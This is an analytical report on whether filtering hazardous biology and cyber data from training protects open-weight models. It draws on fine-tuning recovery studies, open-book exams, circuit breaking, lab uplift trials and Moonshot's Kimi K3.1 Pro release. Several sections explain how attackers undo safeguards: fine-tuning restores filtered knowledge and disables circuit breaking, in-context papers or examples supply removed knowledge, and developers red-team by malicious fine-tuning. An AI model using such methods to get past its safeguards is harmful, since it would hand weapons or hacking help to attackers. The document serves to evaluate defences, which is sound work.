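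Their control weakens that interpretation. The Evo 2 probe's correlation was only 53% higher than that of a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no comparable training on DNA sequences. Llama therefore reached a correlation of about 0.10, roughly two thirds of Evo 2's, probably because the probes learned from the measurements they were fitted to. On influenza, the best Evo 2 probe reached a correlation of 0.46, 77% above Llama's. That is better evidence of relevant knowledge in the network, although it comes from a single kind of virus and only 369 records. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations on mutations as modest and say that the model is not readily exploitable.

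### What carries over to language models

O'Brien and colleagues presented filtering as resistant to fine-tuning, and Maiwald and colleagues concluded that it is not durable, but their attacks were more alike than these conclusions suggest. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 305 million tokens, using about 13 exaFLOPs, and it recovered only part of its lost knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter protein model needed about a billion tokens to recover fully on the test where it recovered most slowly, and their 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. If they had stopped at 305 million tokens, they could also have reported a model that had not fully recovered.

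The difficulty of getting data is less likely to carry over from protein models to language models, because an attacker can download viral sequences but would find hazardous text harder to collect. Apart from skill, compute is therefore nearly all an attacker needs to restore a protein model's filtered capabilities, but it may be a small part of the effort for a language model.

Someone who wants an unfiltered protein model can also train one from scratch. By the same arithmetic as before, pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $19,000, so that is the most the filter could have cost an attacker who had the data and expertise. Training a leading language model costs far more, so a filter there could add much more to an attacker's costs.

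Filtering text is also less exact than looking up a label, so the protein results may overstate how much a text filter removes, even if they overstate how easily an attacker could put the knowledge back.

Larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of compute. The experimental design may explain part of this difference. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, which makes any given amount of fine-tuning a smaller share of pretraining.

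A protein model like ESM-2 takes only protein sequences as input. An attacker who wants to give it new knowledge about a virus has to retrain it or attach other software, whereas a language model can use a scientific paper pasted into its prompt.

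## Information supplied by documents, search and reasoning

A language model answers a question using its weights and its context, which is the text it is reading at the time. The context includes the question, any documents from a user or a search tool, and whatever the model has written so far. Filtering affects only the weights. Models learn to answer questions about a passage by training on text about all kinds of subjects, so they can still do so when the passage is about a subject their developer removed from the training data.

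The 13-billion-parameter model talkie is an extreme case. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, sixty years before the programming language Python appeared. They showed talkie and smaller models of the same kind a few Python functions and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some of the problems, but every correct program was either one line long or a small change to an example, and models trained on the modern web did far better. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Examples in the context made up for some of the missing training, but only when they already contained most of the answer.

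### An open-book exam

O'Brien and colleagues tested how supplying relevant text affects models' answers to questions about hazardous biology. They took 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer unaided, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They also told Claude to try not to make the correct answer the longest. Each model then answered the questions "closed-book", with only the question in the prompt, and "open-book", with the abstract included.

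The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book exam, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because the best answers combine the text with background knowledge. This is plausible because they told Claude to write questions that needed solid background knowledge even with the paper open.

The exam was easy in one respect because each model received exactly the right abstract and nothing irrelevant or misleading, as if a search tool had worked perfectly. A real attacker has to find the right paper and decide what to believe when papers disagree.

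In other respects the exam probably understates what a filtered model could do with outside information. These models were trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, which is enough for an abstract and a question but not for most full papers. They also weren't trained to use tools or work through a task in many steps. A leading model in 2026 can search for papers, read many of them and compare what they report. The exam shows that the filtered models could still understand short passages of advanced biology, but it didn't test whether they could combine findings from several papers or plan an experiment.

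Supplying text also spares an attacker from collecting a large dataset for fine-tuning, since an abstract is only a few hundred tokens. But the attacker needs to know which question to ask, which may be hard for someone new to the subject.

The same result can be an advantage for a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter the model's training data, then connect the model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users. But the developer of an open-weight model can't control which documents people supply to it.

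### Adding circuit breaking

A filtered model can still understand text about the removed subject, and circuit breaking tries to take away that ability. Each layer of a model represents text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Circuit breaking adds small trainable parts to several layers and trains them on both harmless and hazardous documents. The training keeps the arrow in its original direction for harmless documents but turns it at right angles to that direction for hazardous ones, so that later layers can't use what earlier layers worked out. O'Brien and colleagues applied this to six of their models' 32 layers. They also tried a version that trains the model to resist giving unwanted answers while its internal activity is disturbed to provoke them.

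Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly on the open-book exam even though the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking also helped when the researchers put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt. Models with filtering alone then gave more correct answers about the hazardous subject than models with circuit breaking alone, and models with both were robust to this attack. But filtering resisted prompts that a program had optimised to draw out the knowledge better than circuit breaking did.

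The combination fails once somebody fine-tunes the model. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book exam, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking. The model can then use hazardous text again, and the text supplies the knowledge that filtering kept out. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia disabled circuit breaking in the earlier tests, so an attacker who has the right papers might not need a hazardous training set.

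The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by training the models on false biology, but this failed too. One reason they suggest is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, which gave the models unrelated errors instead of a consistent set of false beliefs. Another possible problem is that an attacker who fine-tunes the model on genuine papers might also teach it to disregard the false ones. Research summarised in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that language models can learn to give less weight to a source when other training data contradicts it.

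### Whether search makes the model redundant

O'Brien and colleagues replied to the open-book result in a footnote to their 2025 paper. They wrote that if an attacker has a search tool that can find the hazardous text, the model probably adds little, because the attacker could use the tool without the model.

In the study led by Stephen Casper and Kyle O'Brien, fine-tuning raised the filtered models' scores, and putting an abstract in the prompt nearly closed the gap with the unfiltered model. These results don't support Casper's statement in the University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

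O'Brien withdrew the footnote's argument in autumn 2026. He wrote that he had relied too much on what chatbots were like in the summer of 2025, when they gave no obvious help to an attacker who already had search tools or the relevant data. He knows how to program, yet he now gets an enormous amount of help from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. He also worries that the paper made filtering look too good, and thinks it should have stressed that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model and still be insufficient when anyone can download the weights. A robust safeguard would also have to stop the model from reasoning about the subject in context, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

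The footnote's argument works if the model only finds and repeats text. But an agent can also notice what is missing from the text, plan the next step and fix mistakes. For example, the engineer who fine-tuned Evo 2 in a weekend had no background in biology. A search engine could have found the method and some of the code, which were already public, but Claude Code turned them into a working experiment.

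O'Brien's own experience is less direct evidence about filtered models. His agents were trained on huge amounts of code, and a program that fails usually produces an error message within seconds. A model without virology in its training data, reading virology papers for the first time, would be more like a clever newcomer to the field. It could still do a lot of useful work, but it might not recognise a bad protocol or identify the more reliable of two papers. The open-book exam can't show how much such a model would help someone, because it tested models on their own. A better experiment would give people the same task and search tools, and compare those with no agent, a filtered agent and an unfiltered agent.

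### Working out what the filter removed

Even without hazardous documents, a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general science. If it could, filtering would be most effective on models too weak to be dangerous. To stop a model from working out this knowledge, a developer would have to weaken its reasoning or also remove much of chemistry and biology from its training data, and either would make the model less useful.

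A model might infer some of the missing information during training by combining hints from many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests this idea on harmless facts. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving distances and directions between known cities and five unnamed ones. One unnamed city appeared only as "City 50337", and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. No single statement identified the city, but the fine-tuned model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, models fine-tuned only on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could often state the rule.

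These results are a warning for developers who filter, but the tasks were much easier than reconstructing a dangerous subject. The model saw about 5,000 statements about each city, all pointing to the same answer. It already knew where Paris was, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar place. A successful filter would also remove that kind of background knowledge. Even on these tasks, the models were unreliable and failed to learn some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which suggests that the ability grows with general capability.

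*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reports weaker results. All the models in that study had trouble combining facts they had learned in training, even when the related facts were next to each other in the training text. They could easily do the same reasoning when the facts were in the prompt. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. The improvement when the facts were in the prompt may matter more, because models now commonly write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model can recall one harmless fact, write it down, recall another and then combine them as if both had been in the prompt.

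Strong models can also reach results that nobody had published. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a particle physics formula that could not have been in its training data, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it. Physicists had long assumed that certain interactions between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, cancel out in the simplest approximation, but the formula covers a special case in which they don't. This wasn't a test of filtering, because nobody had removed particle physics from GPT-5.2's training data, and the formula follows from equations that physicists already had.

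Much of the biology that a filter removes can't be derived from equations. One WMDP question asks which mutations appeared consistently in an experiment on the airborne spread of H5N1 influenza in mammals. A model could make an informed guess from general biology, but it can know the answer only if it has read a report of the result. Another question asks for the key attributes of an effective bioterrorist agent, and a model with broad training could probably work out a fair answer without having read one. Both questions count equally towards a model's WMDP score, so the score doesn't show which kind of knowledge filtering has removed.

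In the tests of talkie, leaving a period out of the training data similarly removed many facts about that period without doing much damage to general skills. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design trained on the modern web. The two performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie was behind on factual knowledge. Removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Talkie was also worse at predicting short descriptions of historical events from after 1930, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s.

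Talkie also shows how easily a leak can look like reasoning. Some later text had got past its filter, so the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws, which could be mistaken for a forecast. If a model with a weapons filter gives a correct answer, the developer likewise doesn't know whether the answer came from a leak or from reasoning. It is as useful to an attacker in either case, but a better filter would help only if the cause was a leak.

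Reconstructing a whole procedure is harder than answering one question, because an error in any detail can ruin the procedure. Suppose a procedure depends on ten details that the model has never read, and the model works out each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is *q*¹⁰, which is about 11% if *q* is 0.8 and about 60% if *q* is 0.95, so a moderate improvement in reasoning can make a large difference. Feedback can help even more, because if the attacker can test each detail separately, the model doesn't have to get everything right the first time.

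One reason to expect filtering to work better for biology than for hacking is that a biological experiment can take weeks and may fail without revealing why, while an agent can often test an attack on a copy of the target software in seconds. Finding a flaw in a program also depends on understanding code, which a programming model has to learn anyway. A developer can remove descriptions of particular vulnerabilities and attack tools, but that leaves most of the skill in place, which may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept some cyber ability after Moonshot's filtering. Rathi and Radford describe a related limitation of their method. Their classifier finds text that contains knowledge of a subject, but some text that makes a model more capable in that subject may not mention it.

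Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that a search tool brings into its context. They think filtering would still help then, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, giving a monitoring program more text in which to spot misuse. This benefit applies only to hosted models.

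## From missing knowledge to lower risk

A low WMDP score shows that a model can't recall certain facts, but the risk of releasing the model depends on what people manage to do with its help. Besides knowing those facts, someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would have to plan the project, get materials, carry out laboratory procedures and troubleshoot them. If something other than missing facts stops most people, a filter that removes those facts may prevent little harm.

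### A trial in a real laboratory

Some tests come closer to real work than WMDP does. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, distinguishes knowledge benchmarks from applied benchmarks and uplift studies. Applied benchmarks give a model research tasks, while uplift studies measure whether people do better with AI than without it. One of the harder benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers troubleshooting laboratory problems. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

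*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models this good at exams help people in a laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had ordinary internet access, and the other could also use leading models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a viral vector of a kind used in gene therapy.

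Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

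This estimate gives a rough ceiling on what filtering those models could have achieved against novices. If AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by *u*, removing all of its help lowers that chance by

1 − 1/*u*.

If *u* is 1.42, the reduction is about 30%. It rises to 62% at the top of the range. At the bottom, the model gives no help, so filtering has none to remove. The real reduction would probably be smaller than these figures, because a filtered model could still explain how to use the equipment.

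### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that no text can supply. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that a lack of skill is often a bigger barrier for an untrained person than a lack of knowledge. If so, filtering out knowledge would do less to reduce risk.

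*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the trial's chat logs and notebooks, points to another cause. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them, and many in the AI group used the wrong ones. The original study counted 56 people in that group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

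Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice, and according to the analysis, 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might find a larger effect, which would leave more for a filter to remove. But choosing the pieces mainly required comparing sequences that the participants already had, and filtering out virology papers wouldn't necessarily remove a model's ability to do that.

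*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that inexperience is a weak defence in any case. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. According to the paper, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells. Completing a whole sequence of tasks was much harder, and about 6% of all participants managed it.

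AI's help to novices is much easier to see in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on problems from eight biology benchmarks as novices with only the internet. The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. A model's own score can therefore overstate how much it will help a beginner, though a more skilled user might benefit more.

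### Why filtering weakens the proxy

Benchmarks used to be useful mainly for ruling out danger. Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial, writes for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that companies could once show that their models scored below experts, but that models now beat experts on most of these tests. Filtering could lower the scores again.

A low score after filtering is less reassuring than the same score from an old, weak model. Righetti notes that scores in different subjects tend to rise together, which is one reason a test of harmless facts can indicate dangerous skills. A model that scored badly on virology in 2023 was probably also bad at planning experiments and reading papers. Filtering breaks this connection by lowering the virology score while leaving most other abilities in place. A filtered model from 2026 could match the older model's WMDP score and still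 be far more useful to someone who gives it the right papers.

Newer benchmarks test more of those other abilities. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, sets 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments, because the tidy figures in scientific papers leave out the failures and conflicting results of ordinary work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends giving AI agents tasks that match individual steps on a pathway to harm. Researchers could use such tasks to see which steps a filter makes harder.

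No benchmark can safely test the whole pathway. Checking a dangerous design in a laboratory would mean creating the threat (*DRYLAB-Bench*, 2026). *DRYLAB-Bench* instead compares an agent's proposed mutations with laboratory measurements that the agent hasn't seen.

Uplift trials give more direct evidence, but they are slow. Righetti reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He suggests running such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if one finds a problem. He adds that this works only when a developer can reverse a release, which rules out open weights. None of these studies compares a filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart, so there is no way yet to tell how much less real help a model gives when filtering lowers its WMDP score.

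### Who the attacker is

The people in these trials resemble a novice who uses a model without modifying it. Filtering is most likely to work against this person, who has no dataset, can't fine-tune a model and may not know which papers to look for. Most such people would fail at the laboratory work anyway, which reduces the amount of harm a filter can prevent but not the proportion. If an attack needs both knowledge and skill, and the two are independent, halving the chance of getting the knowledge halves the chance of success, however small it was.

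A filtering claim is weak evidence about the risk from a group with trained biologists, a machine-learning engineer and a suitable dataset. The group's members already know much of what the filter removed, can afford the compute to train it back into the model, and are better able than novices to notice when the model is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their own attacks give only a lower bound on what could be done to their models. There is also little evidence of any other kind about the risk from such groups. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

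Most people don't need to fine-tune a model themselves, because they can download one that someone else has altered. Once one person with the data and skill restores the missing knowledge and uploads the result, a novice can use it as easily as the original. The relevant measure is then how much effort and money the restoration would take for the most capable person willing to share the result, rather than for a typical attacker.

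Suppose *n* people are able to retrain a model, and each has an independent probability *p* of doing so and sharing the result within a year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person who tries has a 0.5% chance of succeeding (*p*), the chance that at least one succeeds is 39% for 100 people and over 99% for 1,000. A filter that makes retraining harder lowers both *p* and the number of people who try (*n*), but it has to lower them a lot to make this chance small.

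Someone who shares a retrained model might mean no harm. A vaccine researcher who finds a filtered model useless for virology has a good reason to retrain it and let colleagues use it. But far fewer people want a model that knows virology than want one that never refuses, so retrained biology models may appear more slowly than models without refusals have.

### Absolute and added risk

How a filter is judged also depends on what the release is compared with. Absolute risk is the harm expected from people using the model. Marginal risk is the risk the release adds to a baseline, which could be a world with only the internet or one with the models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that organisations use the concept of marginal risk inconsistently. The two uplift studies of novices used the internet as their baseline, so they don't measure what one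 more model adds to the existing ones.

A working filter counts in a model's favour under the absolute standard, whatever other developers do. Under the added-risk standard, its value depends on what they have already released. If an unfiltered open-weight model of similar ability is available, a new model adds little risk with or without a filter, so the filtering claim hardly matters. The claim matters most when the new model is the most capable one available, because an unfiltered version would give people help they couldn't get elsewhere.

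Older, unfiltered models can partly undo the benefit of filtering. Someone could ask an older model for the missing facts and paste them into a more capable filtered model, or use the older one to write training text for that model. Zhang and colleagues let participants use several models together because they expected real attackers to do the same. Comparing models one at a time would not measure the risk from this combined use.

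Comparing a release with existing models avoids counting help that people could easily get anyway as a risk of the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison but says most evaluations don't make it systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow, since people may fine-tune the model later. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's account of how it assessed its own open-weight models, says that finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient".

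The baseline also rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this makes added risk a bad standard, especially for open weights, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a downloaded one. If each release is allowed to add 5% to the risk left by the one before, 30 releases can more than quadruple the risk. The standard also weakens the incentive to filter, because once one careless developer releases an unfiltered model, others can say that releasing another adds almost no risk.

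### Controlling the removed data

How long a filter keeps working depends partly on whether people can get the data it removed. Viral protein sequences are public, but if they were hard to get, filtering them out of a protein model's training data would be a more serious obstacle. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that controls outside the model are especially important for biological models, which can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request.

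Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting a narrow set of data before developers can train on it. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) according to what a model might learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Open |
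| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known ones | Screening in advance |

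At the upper levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure system where they run their code on the data and take out only results that have passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers could appeal decisions, and the restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

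These controls would apply to every developer, including those who don't filter their data. They would also make a filtered model harder to retrain, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this would reduce the concern about releasing weights openly. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models needed data from a virus family to make good predictions about it, which they call encouraging for data controls. Maiwald and a coauthor, Oliver Crook, also worked on the proposal for these controls.

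The proposal's main limitation is that it covers only newly created data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their models with public sequences, which these rules would not have restricted. The controls would be more effective for future data, especially laboratory measurements of how mutations change a virus, which take money and expertise to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements matter more than sequences alone, but they acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus functions from sequences, and that they would need to revise their levels if such prediction works well in general. They also say that the system depends on other countries adopting similar rules, since data crosses borders easily.

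The proposal would do less for language models because text filters mostly remove published papers and web pages, and access to these can no longer be restricted.

### How far a claim should move an estimate

Careful and careless developers can both say that they filtered their data, and a careless one may believe that its filter worked. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much evidence such a claim provides.

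Suppose 100 developers are about to release similar models. Thirty are careful, and their filters keep the hazardous subject out. The other 70 use a short list of keywords, and their models learn the subject anyway. Set the risk from a careless developer's model at 100 and the risk from a careful developer's model at 40. Before any developer has said anything, the expected risk of a model chosen at random is

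0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82.

Now suppose 27 of the 30 careful developers make a filtering claim, and so do 42 of the 70 careless ones. Of the 69 developers who make the claim, 39% are careful, so the expected risk of a model from this group is about 77. The claim lowers the estimate by about 7%. Someone who took it at face value would lower the estimate to 40.

The size of the change depends on how much more often careful developers make the claim. In terms of odds,

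odds of careful after the claim = odds before × (share of careful developers who claim / share of careless developers who claim)

= 3/7 × (0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.64.

If every developer made the claim, the last ratio would be 1 and the claim would carry no information, even though the careful developers' filters worked. Evidence is much more informative when a careless developer would struggle to produce it. Suppose 18 careful developers publish error rates and the results of fine-tuning attacks, and only four careless ones manage to publish anything as convincing. The expected risk for this group is 51.

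All of this assumes that people use the models as released. If others retrain the careful developers' models and share them, the risk from those models might rise from 40 to 70:

| What the developer has published | Share who are careful | Expected risk as released | Expected risk with retrained copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filtering claim | 10% | 94 | 97 |
| A filtering claim | 39% | 77 | 88 |
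| Detailed evidence | 82% | 51 | 75 |

When retrained copies are in circulation, a developer's unsupported claim to have filtered the data lowers the estimated risk only from 91 to 88. Even someone who was certain that the developer had been careful could not put the risk below 70, because better evidence about a filter does not make the removed knowledge harder to restore.

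## What developers have claimed when releasing weights

Companies used claims about their training data differently in four open-weight releases between August 2025 and November 2026. OpenAI filtered weapons material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but cites a test attack on the model when it explains the release. Thinking Machines Lab based its decision to release Inkling on tests and treats data curation as unproven. Reflection's safety filter for Beam removed material such as personal data. Moonshot measured the effect of removing data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training set, and the model still solved 81% of the hacking tasks in the company's test.

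### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, although its reinforcement learning had included security tasks.

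Moonshot made both cuts after pretraining. The launch post on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the new model starts from what K3 had already learned. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports more broadly that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from "the training corpus", which a reader could take to mean all of the model's training data.

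When filtering starts matters because the argument for filtering is that a model can't pass on what it never learned. The pretraining corpus of a leading coding model will include descriptions of software flaws and how people exploited them unless a filter removes them, and a filter first applied at mid-training is too late to keep the model from training on them. Rathi and Radford found that filtering lost most of its effect when it started 40% of the way through pretraining. Moonshot started even later, so results from models filtered throughout pretraining don't show how well its filtering will last.

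What K3.1 Pro missed was probably practice more than background knowledge, and someone who downloads it can provide the practice. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as the company trained it, so it gives no recovery cost. A rough estimate is possible from the model's size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses about 104 billion at a time. Fine-tuning it on roughly 300 million tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their much smaller models, would take about

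6 × 104 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

At the speed and price assumed for the protein models, that is about 155 H100-hours, or $620. The model's size would be a bigger problem than the price, because at one byte per parameter the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and training needs more. Reinforcement learning would also cost more than training on text, because the model has to attempt each task many times. These obstacles would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group.

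### A difference of 9.5 points

Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. Maier describes how it works. An agent receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with the usual defences switched on. It has to make the program run code of the agent's choosing, and gets three attempts. Maier and Constantin between them report four scores, all from Moonshot:

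| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference from the percentages. A test of 21 tasks would produce all four exactly, as would a multiple of 21 such as 42 or 63, but no other number of tasks below 200 would.

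If the test has 21 tasks, the model trained without the data completed two fewer than the comparison model, a gap of 9.5 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, which is larger than the gap. The test would need more than 100 tasks for a gap of that size to reach twice its standard error. Two training runs can also differ by chance, and AsiaOne describes the comparison model only as a "similar version" without the risk-reduction measures. Removing the data may well have worked, but the published numbers are weak evidence that it did.

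Even taken at face value, the result can be described as large or small. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, while the share it solved fell by about a tenth. The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3 and the released version gained 47.7, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. K3 was already out in July 2026, and at the rate of progress since then, 9.5 points amounts to two or three weeks of improvement.

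The test could also understate the effect. A model that solves 90.5% of the tasks has little room to score higher, and the two versions might differ more on harder targets. On the other hand, three attempts is not many for an attacker who can leave an agent running overnight, and a weaker model might catch up with more attempts.

Moonshot deserves some credit for making the comparison, although this was easier for Moonshot than for a company that filters pretraining data. Moonshot's removal started after pretraining, which makes it weaker but also easier to measure, because both versions could start from the same pretrained model and Moonshot did not have to pay for pretraining twice. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report the same comparison.

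### What outsiders found

When Moonshot announced the model in late October 2026, nobody outside the company could check these results because it had not yet published the weights. It published them on Hugging Face in early November, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page there includes commands for running the model.

On 8 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an outside test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which covers three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for an AI agent to attack). K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, although neither completed the hardest range.

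NIST, the US standards agency, reports earlier tests of Kimi K3 by its own AI centre and AISI. In a simulated corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. AISI used different cyber ranges for the two Kimi models, so these results don't show exactly how much the newer one improved. But like Moonshot's own test, they indicate that K3.1 Pro is a far more capable attacker than a typical reader of "cut its hacking skills" would expect.

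AISI's published comparison is with a different company's model, so none of this measures the effect of removing the data. K3.1 Pro might have done better on the ranges if Moonshot had left the security data in. The ranges also test broader skills than the in-house benchmark. An agent attacking a network has to explore it, choose targets and carry out a long plan, and Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding and agent training that helps with these tasks.

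AISI published its result more than a month after the weights came out, too late to affect the release.

### What the companies relied on

Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro's weights partly by comparing the model with others. According to AsiaOne, the company does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that, according to Moonshot, closed models released at least three months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also thinks open models help defenders, who can use them to check old code that is rarely reviewed for security. It wants such capabilities to spread gradually.

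A company with that aim only has to stay a few months behind, not bring the score down to a low level, so removing data can help even if it sets the model back only a few weeks. AISI's result roughly fits the claim, since K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was about five months older than the open weights. AISI also thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held at the four to seven months it estimated in July. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

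The claim fails if "frontier" means the best open-weight models. Constantin reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of "what freely available models can do". The removal appears to have achieved this on Moonshot's own test, where it moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to just below it. But K3.1 Pro did push those limits on AISI's ranges.

The choice of comparison matters because a hosted model has protections that downloaded weights lack. Releasing K3.1 Pro could therefore help attackers even though a closed model was equally capable months earlier. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of when a capability will be available without those protections. By that reasoning, releasing a model after closed models have reached the same capability gives defenders time to prepare but does not remove the risk.

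OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open-weight and closed models, and its case for release did not depend on the filter having worked. Wallace and colleagues used what they call malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer acts as an attacker and tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible before release. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. They also trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are cybersecurity exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

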